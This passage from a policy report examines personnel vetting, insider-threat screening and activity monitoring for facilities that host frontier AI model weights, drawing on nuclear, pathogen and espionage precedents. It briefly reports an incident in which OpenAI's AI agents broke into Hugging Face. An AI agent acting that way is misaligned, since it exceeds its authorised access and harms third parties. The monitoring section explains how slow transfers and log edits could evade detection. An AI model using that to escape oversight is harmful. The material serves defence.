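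A local official knows the job and the applicant's colleagues, but may be under pressure to fill a vacancy or may lack experience in judging criminal records. In a 2014 report on industrial radioactive sources, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described two people who had unescorted access to such sources despite extensive criminal histories. One had been convicted of making violent threats. The auditors could not tell whether these were isolated mistakes or a systemic weakness.

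#### The ten-year recheck

Part 37 requires new fingerprints and another FBI records search every ten years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes to end this recheck, because no licence holder has revoked anyone's access as a result of a recheck since the rule took effect in 2013. The commission points out that a reviewing official can already withdraw access whenever new information arrives. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the commission's rules, lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final version.

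The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the rechecks cost all 960 licence holders a total of about $536,000 a year, or roughly $560 each. Refresher security training costs them nearly 20 times as much, and the commission wants to require it every three years instead of every year.

The NRC has a reasonable case that this recheck achieves little. An employer will often hear of an employee's serious conviction long before ten years have passed, and a fingerprint search does not reveal debts or contact with a foreign recruiter. But the evidence has little bearing on more frequent checks that cover more than crime, so a host should not treat the proposal as a reason to vet the people who look after model weights only once.

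### Research reactors

The United States has about 30 licensed research and test reactors, most of them at universities. One is at the University of Texas at Austin's Nuclear Engineering Teaching Laboratory, the lab for which the university buys its special background check package.

Under eCFR's *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*, a university must fingerprint anyone who wants unescorted access to its reactor's vital areas. It must also fingerprint people with unescorted access to the nuclear material if they have the knowledge and ability to misuse or remove it. Before anyone can enter without an escort, a reviewing official approved by the NRC must find them trustworthy and reliable, based on an FBI criminal records check. Employees with a Q, an L or another active government clearance need no new check.

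The university pays the FBI's charge for each set of fingerprints plus an NRC processing fee. The fingerprint rule does not require the university to contact former employers or references, so this is the lightest of the three checks and the easiest for a planted student with a clean record to pass.

The rule may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would make security rules for nuclear sites more flexible, including rules on who gets access. It is not yet clear how much this would affect research reactors.

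### Could the model be copied for weights?

A university could adopt most of the Part 37 procedure now, without a new law. It can ask staff for consent, contact employers, find independent references and name an official to decide who gets access. The example centre has 30 people working as administrators or in security and key custody. If each had three past employers, one university and three referees, the centre would have to make 210 inquiries, which would take one person a few weeks, plus the time spent waiting for replies.

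The FBI's part is harder to copy. An ordinary employer cannot simply send its staff's fingerprints to the bureau, and the select agent assessments rest on a law that Congress passed in 2002. A similar law for model weights would give universities some of the government information that the SL5 Task Force considers valuable. Most foreign researchers could also qualify under it, unlike with a Q or L clearance. However, recent arrivals would still be hard to check, and Congress would need to rewrite the list of restricted persons, because it is built around crime and terrorism while the threat to weights comes mainly from capable foreign states.

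The definition of access would apply very well to model weights. If access includes the ability to obtain the weights, the rules would cover a storage administrator who never uses the model and a contractor with a password for remote support. The escort rule would also work in a machine room, but for a remote login someone would have to watch the session and be able to stop it.

Hosts could also make vetting stricter for more dangerous models, as the select agent rules do for more dangerous materials. People with access to a model no more capable than freely available ones might need only ordinary campus checks, while access to a frontier model might justify a suitability assessment and a clearance-style investigation.

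#### Skill, missing vials and time

A person who steals a pathogen needs the skill to keep it alive, grow it and spread it. The reactor rule also takes skill into account, and does not require fingerprints from people outside the vital areas who lack the knowledge to misuse or remove nuclear material. Copying model weights takes much less skill, and the person who copies them need not know how to run the model. A vetting programme for weights should therefore include technicians and guards whom the reactor rule might exempt.

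Theft of a physical object is also easier to notice. A stolen radioactive source, for example, is missing from its shelf. The NRC requires weekly checks on the smaller of the two regulated quantities. The checks were originally meant to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed, but the NRC now proposes to drop them. Pathogens are harder to track because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more, but laboratories still keep inventories and investigate discrepancies. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. One of the nine was found, and the other eight were record-keeping problems.

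When someone copies model weights, the original file stays in place. The only trace may be a log entry that an administrator may be able to delete. A hosting facility that reports no thefts for ten years has therefore given much weaker evidence of its security than a laboratory that can account for every radioactive source.

Part 37 gives a university up to seven working days to remove someone from its access list, although it must also act promptly to stop that person from reaching the material. An administrator whose account still works could copy model weights long before the seven days are up, so a host should close the account before telling the administrator that their access is ending.

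## How many insiders an initial investigation catches

There is no public count of the spies whom background investigations have turned away. The select agent programme publishes its refusals, but they list no suspected spies. Better evidence comes from cases of people who passed an investigation and spied anyway, and from research on how well one screening tool, the polygraph, separates liars from honest people.

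### Americans who spied

The Defense Department founded a research centre called PERSEREC in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radio specialist who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for almost two decades. Its researchers use press reports, court papers and books to record the same facts about each American spy.

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 people. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extends the list to 209. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people who took Defense Department material, classified or not. Many people appear in more than one of these studies.

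| Study | Period | Held a clearance when they began | How long they lasted | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig and Wiskoff, 150 people | 1947 to 2001 | About three-quarters | A fifth spied for five years or more | Money most often |
| Herbig, 209 people | 1947 to 2015 | 138 (66%) | 56 (27%) spied for five years or more | Main motive: money 49%, divided loyalties 25%, a grievance 13% |
| Jaros and colleagues, 83 people | Arrests after November 1985, convictions by 2017 | 53 of the 70 whose status is known (76%) | 11 of 79 lasted more than ten years | Money in 40 cases, ideology in 25, revenge in 13 |

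Most of these people had passed some kind of investigation, usually before they had any plan to spy. Jaros and colleagues found that only nine of the 83 people they studied had sought a job or career in order to take material. Even fewer may have joined with bad intentions, because the researchers' example of this behaviour is an existing employee turning down a promotion to keep their access. Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy, and recommended spending more on checks after a clearance is granted.

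Motives have also changed. According to Herbig, money was the main motive for 63% of spies who began in the 1980s and 37% of those who began after 1990. Over the same period, the share motivated mainly by divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, rose to 35%. A credit check is little use against someone who spies for a cause and takes no payment.

#### Warning signs

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the spies they studied had shown at least one behaviour or condition that counts as a concern under the adjudicative guidelines. The most common were foreign attachments (44%) and debts that made them willing to sell information (39%). Linh Tran, the fictional storage administrator, has both debts and a brother abroad, but many honest people do too. The study had no comparison group of cleared staff who never spied, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how useful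 the guidelines are for identifying spies.

Jaros and colleagues report that all 83 of their offenders broke the guideline on handling protected information before their arrest, which is unsurprising because taking the material is itself a breach. Only 21 matched the guideline on finances. Apart from being male, the offenders had no common demographic profile.

### Who is missing from the lists

PERSEREC can study only people whom the authorities identified and named in public. Its data omit competent spies whom nobody suspects and spies whose cases remain classified. The totals also depend on government policy. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of the threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute. Stings probably bias the sample further, since they tend to catch people careless enough to answer a stranger's offer. At least 28 of the 83 people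 in the 2019 study dealt with an undercover agent or informant at some point.

The figures on how long people spy have a similar problem, because they omit spies who have not been caught. Someone who started in 2010 and was still undetected in 2015 would not be in the data. Marta Velazquez, an American government lawyer, became a Cuban agent in 1983, and the public did not learn of it until 2013. These omissions weaken the evidence for a trend that Herbig calls heartening: 37% of those who began before 1980 spied for at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began after 1990.

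Lists of spies can also make screening look less effective than it is, because they consist almost entirely of people it failed to stop. Someone whom an investigator rejects usually never gets anything to steal, and so never appears on a list. The lists would look much the same whether investigators had stopped nine would-be spies for every one who got through, or none at all.

Glenn Shriver is a rare case of a would-be insider caught before he was hired. Chinese intelligence officers paid him about $70,000 while he applied for American government jobs, including one at the CIA. He lied on his security form and in screening interviews. He was arrested in 2010 and sentenced to four years in prison. It is not public whether the interviews exposed him or investigators already knew about him.

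### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the best-known demonstration. The council, which advises the government on science, studied polygraphs after the Department of Energy began using them to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories. Its hypothetical example has 10,000 employees, including ten spies, all taking a polygraph test.

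| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest people who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | About 1,600 | 1 in 200 |
| To spare honest people | 2 | 8 | About 40 | 1 in 21 |

The results depend on the number of spies, the accuracy of the test, and the score at which the examiner fails someone. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest employee nine times out of ten. Guessing would give an index of 0.50.

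The council also assumed that the scores of spies and of honest employees form bell curves of equal width. An index of 0.90 then puts the centres of the two curves about 1.8 standard deviations (a measure of their width) apart. To catch 80% of spies, the examiner has to set the failing score so low that about 16% of honest employees fail too. With ten spies and 9,990 honest employees, eight spies and about 1,600 honest employees would fail. If the examiner fails only people with the most extreme scores, two of the spies (20%) and about 40 of the honest employees (0.4%) would fail.

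Both rows overstate the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council reports a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, and it expected accuracy in real screening to be lower than 0.90. At 0.86, the same calculation shows nearly 2,500 honest people failing along with the same eight spies. Spies can also train to beat the test.

Real workforces probably contain far fewer spies than one in 1,000. Herbig and Wiskoff count 35 Americans known to have been spying or trying to spy in 1985, the peak year, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. That is about one per 120,000 clearance holders, although some of the 35 had no clearance. Even if the true number of spies was ten times higher, the setting that catches most spies would still fail about 2,400 honest people for each spy it caught.

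Someone who fails a polygraph is much more likely to be guilty in a criminal investigation, where the police already have reason to suspect the people they test. The council considered a weaker test, with an index of 0.80, set to catch half of the guilty. Someone who fails it has an 81% chance of being guilty if half the suspects are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance of being a spy if one employee in 1,000 is a spy.

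A facility with frontier weights might fall between these cases. Suppose a foreign service had placed one agent among the example centre's 30 administrators, security staff and key custodians. A test with an index of 0.90, set to catch 80% of spies, would fail four or five honest people, and anyone who failed would have about a one in seven chance of being the agent. Those odds would justify looking more closely at each person who failed, but not dismissing them. However, nobody can know beforehand whether there is an agent among the 30.

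### The Department of Energy's polygraph policy

The National Research Council called the evidence on polygraph accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak". The news release for its study, the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), said the government should not rely on polygraphs to screen current or prospective employees. The council also noted that several agencies, including the Department of Energy, failed very few of the people they tested, so their tests would miss most spies.

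In 2006, the Department of Energy ended polygraph screening that had no specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) replaced it with a broader "counterintelligence evaluation," which begins with a review of the person's records and can lead to a polygraph.

According to eCFR, the evaluation applies to people with regular access to Top Secret information, including Top Secret weapons data, and to some special programmes. The department can add other posts after a risk assessment, for example in its nuclear weapons agency. It can also choose covered people at random for an evaluation that includes a polygraph, so some screening remains. According to FindLaw, someone with access to classified material who refuses a polygraph normally loses access to the material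 these rules protect, and the department reviews their clearance.

An administrator of a commercial model on an unclassified machine would normally fall outside these rules, and a hosting facility has little reason to copy them. In 2019, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since the council's study and concluded that its quality had barely improved and that the council's findings still stood. Supporters of the polygraph have published more favourable reviews, but these mostly concern questions about a known event, such as a theft, rather than screening.

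### Planted candidates

A planted candidate who uses a real name may lie only once on the form, about foreign contacts, and an investigator has to find evidence of that lie. The referees can be sincere because they know nothing about the arrangement.

Velazquez and Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top Cuba analyst, met as graduate students at Johns Hopkins University, where Velazquez recruited Montes for Cuba. Herbig recounts that in 1985 they flew to Madrid, picked up false passports, continued to Prague for a second set, and went from there to Cuba. Their training included practice polygraph tests. American travel records under their own names would have shown only a trip to Spain. Both then pursued careers in the American government, and Montes passed information to Cuba for about 17 years.

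Cuba also told Kendall Myers, an academic in Washington, to look for a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department in 1985, seven years after he and his wife had started working for Cuba, and got a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance. The couple spied for three decades and took no payment, so a financial check would have found no suspicious income. His wife, who never had a clearance, worked at a bookshop and a bank and copied out the material he brought home.

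An initial investigation can also miss ordinary lies. James Clark had been spying for ten years when he applied for a clearance as a government contractor in 1986. He left out two decades of involvement in radical and Communist groups and still got a Secret clearance. Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six people who gained or kept a clearance while they were spying.

### Stolen identities

When an applicant uses a stolen identity, a background check can return accurate information about the wrong person. North Korea has exploited this on a large scale by having software developers pose as Americans and apply for remote jobs. ClearanceJobs' *Espionage in 2025 Wasn't Cold War Theater* (2026) treats these developers as evidence that even remote hires can give a foreign state access.

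Christina Chapman, an American, helped such workers from her house in Arizona. Employers mailed laptops there, believing their new staff lived at that address, and she kept the machines running so the workers could log in from overseas. Prosecutors said the workers used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. Agents seized more than 90 laptops from the house. In July 2025, a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. The month before, the Justice Department had announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. In a related case, an overseas worker accessed export-controlled files at a California company that develops AI-based military equipment.

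KnowBe4, a company that trains staff in computer security, reported in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its AI team. It had held four video interviews, compared the applicant's face with the photograph on the application, and run a background check, which came back clean. The photograph was a stock image that someone had altered with AI to match the person in the interviews. The company discovered the fraud only when its security software detected malware on the new employee's laptop.

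Meeting new staff in person would stop most of these schemes. A facility can compare each person with their passport photo, take fingerprints, and hand over the laptop on site. If two employees give the same delivery address, it should also ask why. Academic computing centres are more exposed than their hiring rules suggest, because they may never meet many of their outside users.

An identity check does not show who will do the work afterwards. Minh Phuong Vong of Maryland used his own name and American passport to get software jobs, then let a person in China log in and do the work. Thirteen companies paid him more than $970,000 in total. One assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which approved him for a federal identity card.

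### Personality tests and social media

The National Research Council's arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy. Suppose a personality questionnaire correctly classified 90% of spies and 90% of honest people, which would make it far better than the polygraph. If the example centre gave it to all 400 insiders, about 40 honest people would fail. At a rate of one spy per 1,000 people, the centre would probably have no spy.

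Giving the questionnaire only to the 30 people with the most sensitive jobs would cut the false alarms to about three, few enough to follow up carefully. But each person who failed would still have less than a 1% chance of being a spy. A trained candidate could also work out which answers the employer wants.

Such a test could be more useful for more common problems. If 5% of the centre's staff habitually ignored security rules, and the questionnaire was equally accurate at identifying them, it would flag 18 of these 20 people along with 38 others. Nearly a third of those flagged would be people who habitually ignored the rules, and the remedy could be as simple as extra training. The centre would need to choose the test carefully, because under the Americans with Disabilities Act a questionnaire designed to reveal mental illness counts as a medical examination, which an employer may not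 require before making a job offer.

Social media can occasionally reveal something important. Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist with highly classified access, posted about a three-week trip to Belarus in 2011 and boasted that he had visited its president. The FBI began watching him, and he later handed over secrets about tracking submarines in an undercover operation. The posts mattered because the bureau knew what Hoffman had access to. He had served for 20 years by then, so a search before he joined would have found nothing.

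Since 2016, federal investigators have been allowed to consider public posts, but they are not allowed to ask for passwords or access to private accounts. Software that searches thousands of posts for signs of disloyalty has the same false alarm problem as a polygraph. It can also confuse two people with the same name, misread a joke or a foreign language, and miss an account under another name. If it wrongly flagged just 5% of the example centre's 180 graduate students, nine of them would face questions about what they had written. A planted candidate would presumably have an account with nothing suspicious in it. Having a person look for a few specific facts, such as an undeclared employer, seems a better use of the time.

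### The case for screening anyway

The clearest benefit of screening is that it can remove obvious risks without identifying a spy. In 1985, Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed secret congressional testimony. He had lost an earlier job as an FBI clerk, had spent several years in drug rehabilitation and had no clearance. Two months after starting, he took home a pile of classified pages and offered them to the Soviets. The company had lied to government auditors about its security. A rule that kept uncleared staff away from the papers would probably have stopped him.

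A check can also end a spy's access without revealing the spying. In 1990, investigators renewing the clearance of David Boone, an Army codebreaker, noticed his debts and took away his access. They did not know that he had been working for the Soviet Union since 1988, which the FBI established only in 1998.

Rejecting someone who already knows secrets can create a new danger. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard after learning of his drug and alcohol use through a polygraph test. He had been preparing for a post in Moscow, and in revenge he sold what he knew to the Soviets. A hosting facility should therefore finish its checks before it gives anyone access to the weights.

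The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Some people plausibly never apply because they expect an investigator to find something, but nobody can count them. The National Research Council accepted that even a lenient polygraph programme might deter spies if staff were unsure how lenient it was. It also warned that fear of a false accusation could put off good applicants. Fear of a check can also backfire. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft company Northrop, had large debts in 1984 and was due for a reinvestigation. He expected to lose his clearance and his job, so he tried to sell secrets about stealth technology, and received two life sentences.

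Screening also creates duties that the authorities can enforce later. Herbig notes that many criminal complaints for espionage begin by citing the nondisclosure agreement that the accused signed. People with clearances must also report foreign contacts. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii, was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student and hid it by giving a masculine version of her name on his disclosure forms. The rule did not stop him from passing her secrets, but it meant he could not plausibly claim that he thought he didn't have to report the relationship.

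A university's own form has less legal force, since lying to an employer is not in itself a federal crime. But the university can use the employment contract or user agreement to make a false answer about foreign employment, funding or contacts grounds for closing the person's account immediately. It would then need to prove only that the person lied, which is much easier than proving that they are a spy.

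## Continuous vetting and monitoring after access is granted

Most known spies had already passed an investigation when they began spying, so a facility also has to watch for changes after it grants access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on lessons from personnel security for people who work on AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) add that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gave them. To watch for changes in people who already have access, the US government has replaced occasional reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which checks records of their lives outside work. A facility has to monitor what they do on its own computers separately.

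### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

The Defense Department used to reinvestigate its roughly 4 million clearance holders every five to ten years, according to Federal Times' *All DOD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). An arrest or foreclosure between reinvestigations could go unnoticed for years. By October 2021, the department had moved all its clearance holders to continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council is the interagency body leading the reform, which began in 2018.

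*DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) reports that defense contractors' staff now update their questionnaire every five years. They must still report foreign contacts and other changes themselves.

The automated checks search criminal records, suspicious financial transactions, foreign travel records, terrorism databases, public records and credit reports, according to Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021). DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* and *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a guide from a jobs board for people with clearances, describe what happens next:

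1. A database returns something that crosses a set threshold, such as an arrest, and DCSA's software creates an alert.
2. An analyst confirms that the record belongs to the right person, that it is serious enough to investigate, and that nobody has already considered it.
3. Investigators and adjudicators gather the facts, which can include the person's own explanation.
4. Adjudicators decide whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance.

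Continuous vetting can flag a serious crime quickly. On 31 July 2021, DCSA received an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder and assault, a day after the incident, according to the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). Under the old system, the employee's next review would have been five and a half years later. But the government chose this example to show the system at its best. Police enter a warrant for attempted murder almost immediately, while an unpaid debt can take months to reach a credit file. A conversation with a foreign recruiter at a conference won't appear in these records at all.

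#### Enrolment and alerts

By the end of June 2026, 78% of the vetted federal workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Those not yet enrolled are mostly in less sensitive jobs. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Workforce* (2025) cites the council's statement that all national security personnel had already been enrolled. Among "public trust" staff, who could harm confidence in the government but not national security, the figure was 54%. About 948,000 of the people enrolled, roughly a quarter, work for private companies, according to the trade news site Executive Gov.

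In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) told Congress on behalf of GAO that the number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. For *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a July 2026 post on the same jobs board, Jones measured the bars on an unlabelled government chart and found that alerts with new information peaked near 125,000 a quarter in mid-2025, then fell to about 50,000. The council has not explained the drop.

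Jones also cites an official rate of 1.13 new alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, the example centre's 400 insiders would generate about 18 alerts a year, and its 30 administrators, security staff and key custodians would generate one or two. One person could handle that workload alongside another job, but the centre cannot buy most of the records.

The council's quarterly figures do not show how many people lost a clearance after an alert, which is the number a planner would most want. The number of alerts alone does not show whether a programme is catching many dangerous people or mostly late credit card payments.

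#### Delays and cost

In mid-2026, the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delayed improvements to continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness. The council is introducing continuous vetting in three stages, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, each of which checks more than the last. National security staff are at 1.5, and the council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal year 2028.

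Much of the delay comes from a computer system called National Background Investigation Services. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016 and planned to finish in 2019. Czyz testified that the department had spent $2.4 billion on it and the older systems by the end of fiscal year 2024, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO found the new cost estimate reliable but the schedule still unreliable. The expected completion date for the whole reform has slipped from 2026 to 2028, and a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the system's delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. Meanwhile, the government runs continuous vetting on its old systems.

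Investigators also have to follow up on alerts, and the backlog of these cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Executive Gov reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractor staff from moving to new jobs, and that DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. A mistaken alert could therefore hold up a laboratory's trusted administrator for months.

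### Continuous vetting at the Department of Energy

Part 710, a Department of Energy rule, allows the department to review a person's background "at any time" while they hold a clearance or a sensitive position. The person must answer the department's questions during continuous vetting, as they had to when they applied, and can lose access if they refuse.

When the department receives worrying information, the local security director must try to resolve it quickly. If the threat is immediate, the director can recommend suspension without asking questions first. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the department to immediately notify the person's employer and any other agency known to have cleared the person. This notification is worth copying, because an engineer who services machines at two universities could otherwise lose access at one and keep a working password at the other.

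None of this covers an administrator who has neither a clearance nor a sensitive position, even at a national laboratory. Many people at open-science laboratories have only a basic federal badge, and the government does not plan to offer continuous vetting for its low-risk workforce until September 2027. If a laboratory hosts an unclassified model before then, it will need its own checks for these staff.

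### The Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy supervises some staff far more closely through its Human Reliability Program (10 CFR Part 712). The programme covers people who work with nuclear explosives or the most dangerous category of nuclear material, as well as those in some other sensitive posts. In addition to checking for records of trouble, as continuous vetting does, it assesses whether a person is physically and mentally fit to do the job safely.

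A candidate normally needs a Q clearance first. Certification then involves several separate reviews:

1. The supervisor considers how the person behaves at work, including dishonesty, uncontrolled anger, money trouble, broken safety rules and marked changes in mood.
2. A physician examines the person, and a psychologist interviews them and gives them a psychological test. The interview takes place every year and the test every three years.
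3. The person takes drug and alcohol tests, then faces random ones at least once every 12 months.
4. Security staff review the person's file, and the person completes a counterintelligence evaluation.
5. A manager weighs the results, and a certifying official decides.

The certificate lasts at most 12 months. Between reviews, certified staff must report anything about themselves or a certified colleague that could affect reliability, such as a new medicine that causes drowsiness.

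A supervisor who has a concern must take the person off the sensitive work immediately. Under Part 712, this is a precaution rather than a finding that the person is unfit, and it is not by itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. Officials can then investigate and return the person to work, perhaps with restrictions. Anyone who loses certification for good can ask for a hearing.

A key custodian at the example centre might stop sleeping after their marriage ends. Under a rule like this, the supervisor could move the custodian to other work for three weeks at full pay. Without it, the supervisor would have to either do nothing or start something that looks like a disciplinary case. Most supervisors would do nothing, and the custodian would have a strong reason to hide the problem.

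A university could adopt the supervisor's review and the paid removal fairly easily, but it should be wary of the medical part. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally allows an employer to ask current staff about their health only when the questions relate to the job and the employer has a real business need for the answers. An employer can show this more easily for someone who assembles a warhead than for someone who manages storage. Martin and Mercer also warn that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence, so the legal risk and the burden on staff of annual psychological tests would be hard to justify.

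### What auditors found in the insider threat programme

Information about staff is split among the office that vets them, their supervisors, and the office that keeps computer logs. Federal agencies with classified networks have had to run insider threat programmes since 2011, largely to bring this information together. The Department of Energy set up its programme in 2014.

In 2023, GAO reported that the US Department of Energy had still not put in place seven required insider threat measures, even though independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. The department did not formally track its responses to them. It had not ensured that employees learned to recognise and report a possible insider threat, and had not clearly defined the responsibilities of the contractors that run most of its laboratories.

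GAO traced much of this to how the department had divided the work. The senior official in charge of the programme belonged to the security office, but the counterintelligence office controlled incident analysis and response, and it reported separately to the Secretary of Energy. The department had also not worked out how much staff and money the programme needed, and its budget had no dedicated funds for the contractor-run weapons sites to carry out their share of it.

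The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO publishes the status of each. A laboratory that plans to rely on the programme for people near model weights should check whether the department has decided who analyses an alert and who pays for the contractor's share of the work.

The same problem could easily arise at a university. Human resources knows that an administrator has resigned, the research office knows about a second job abroad, and the computing centre can see which files the administrator opened last night. Nobody will see the pattern unless one named person is allowed to combine these facts.

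### Monitoring computer activity

Record checks cannot detect model weights being copied, and an administrator with no debts, arrests or foreign travel can still start a transfer. Activity monitoring collects records of logins, file reads, commands and network traffic, and compares them with rules or with the account's usual activity.

At a research centre, most of the classic warning signs are also ordinary behaviour.

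| Signal | Ordinary explanation | What would make it serious |
|---|---|---|
| A bulk read of the weight files | The model restarts and loads all its weights | A person's account does the reading, or a program nobody approved |
| A new password, key or access token | A student joins or a laptop breaks | It opens the weights and matches no approved request |
| Activity at odd hours | Overnight jobs, deadlines, colleagues in other time zones | An administrator logs in to a weights server when no maintenance is due |
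| A large outgoing transfer | Scientists move datasets every day | It starts on a machine that can reach the weights |
| A program reads another program's memory | Someone is investigating a crash | The memory holds decrypted weights |
| A gap in the logs | A full disk or an upgrade | It coincides with an administrator's session |

If the centre runs eight copies of a 2-terabyte model, each full restart reads 16 terabytes. An alarm with a 1-terabyte threshold would go off every time, and staff would soon ignore it. A thief who made one extra copy during a restart would increase the traffic by only an eighth.

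A thief could also spread the copying over a month. That would mean transferring about 67 gigabytes a day, less than 0.1 per cent of what a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry. Software that looks for unusual traffic volumes would probably miss it.

Setting narrow rules around the weights is therefore better than looking for strange behaviour across the whole centre. If only the serving software needs to read the files, the system can refuse every other account and alert someone at the first attempt. The machines that hold the weights can be on a separate part of the network with no route to the internet, so that any outgoing connection is suspicious, whatever its size. These rules work less well where researchers study the model's internals, because their programs legitimately need to read the weights. In that case, the centre would have to approve each program and keep its output on the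 same protected machines.

Administrators should not be able to edit the logs that record their own work. The centre can copy each event to a separate machine as it happens, and have someone without access to the weights control that machine. Someone with the authority to cut a connection also has to be on duty at all hours. A centre that cannot afford round-the-clock staffing could block suspicious transfers automatically and accept that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

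### What a university can run without government data

Most of the useful measures after hiring don't require a federal database. They matter most for people who can copy the weights or control the keys, and a university would needlessly lose goodwill by imposing them on every student with a query account.

**Self-reporting.** All staff with access to the weights, whatever their nationality, should report foreign trips, outside job offers, new funding, arrests, and approaches from anyone unusually interested in the model. Most reports should lead to help, such as a clean laptop for the trip or advice about a consultancy offer. If a researcher loses access for two weeks after reporting a conference in Shanghai, other researchers will not report similar trips. An honest employee who receives an odd offer may well report it, and that could reveal an operation aimed at several colleagues, even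 though a recruited spy will lie on the form.

**Annual rechecks.** Repeating a basic criminal check every year for the 30 people in the most sensitive jobs would cost the centre $870 a year at the University of Texas's price of $29 each. The SL5 draft proposes rescreening weights custodians about once a year. The centre would need consent for each new report, or a consent form that lawfully covers later ones. A review of permissions is probably more useful than the criminal check, because insiders often accumulate access. Every year, someone outside the team should list what each account can reach and remove any access the job no longer requires.

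**Leaving procedures.** People leave a job in stages at a university. A student defends a thesis in May, keeps an account over the summer to finish a paper, and is still a collaborator two years later. The centre should therefore tie access to the weights to an end date that somebody has to renew. When a person leaves or changes duties, staff need to:

- close the accounts, remote sessions, login keys and access tokens, including any on partner systems;
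- change shared passwords and any encryption keys the person could have copied;
- collect badges, laptops and drives, and transfer or stop the person's scheduled jobs;
- check the logs for the preceding weeks, particularly from the day the person accepted another offer;
- tell the person's other host institutions and, for a contractor, the employer.

Exit interviews are also useful because departing employees may be willing to report password sharing that current staff are reluctant to mention.

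A confidential concern line lets staff report changes in a colleague, which they may notice long before any record shows them. Staff are more likely to speak up if the first response is discreet and they do not have to accuse anyone of spying. The line should keep reporters' names confidential and allow anonymous reports. A report should lead to an inquiry but should not be enough to remove someone, since a rival for a promotion could make a false one. The people who run the line should also check complaints for signs of bias, because staff may report a foreign accent more readily than a shared password.

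### The dismissals at OpenAI

Continuous vetting and monitoring programmes give managers a way to remove someone they find inconvenient. A researcher who talks to outsiders, looks at internal records and seems angry with the employer may be leaking information or trying to report a danger.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

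OpenAI called the case a "breach of trust" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also said all three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

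The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his view that the firing was "pretextual". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three also deny leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

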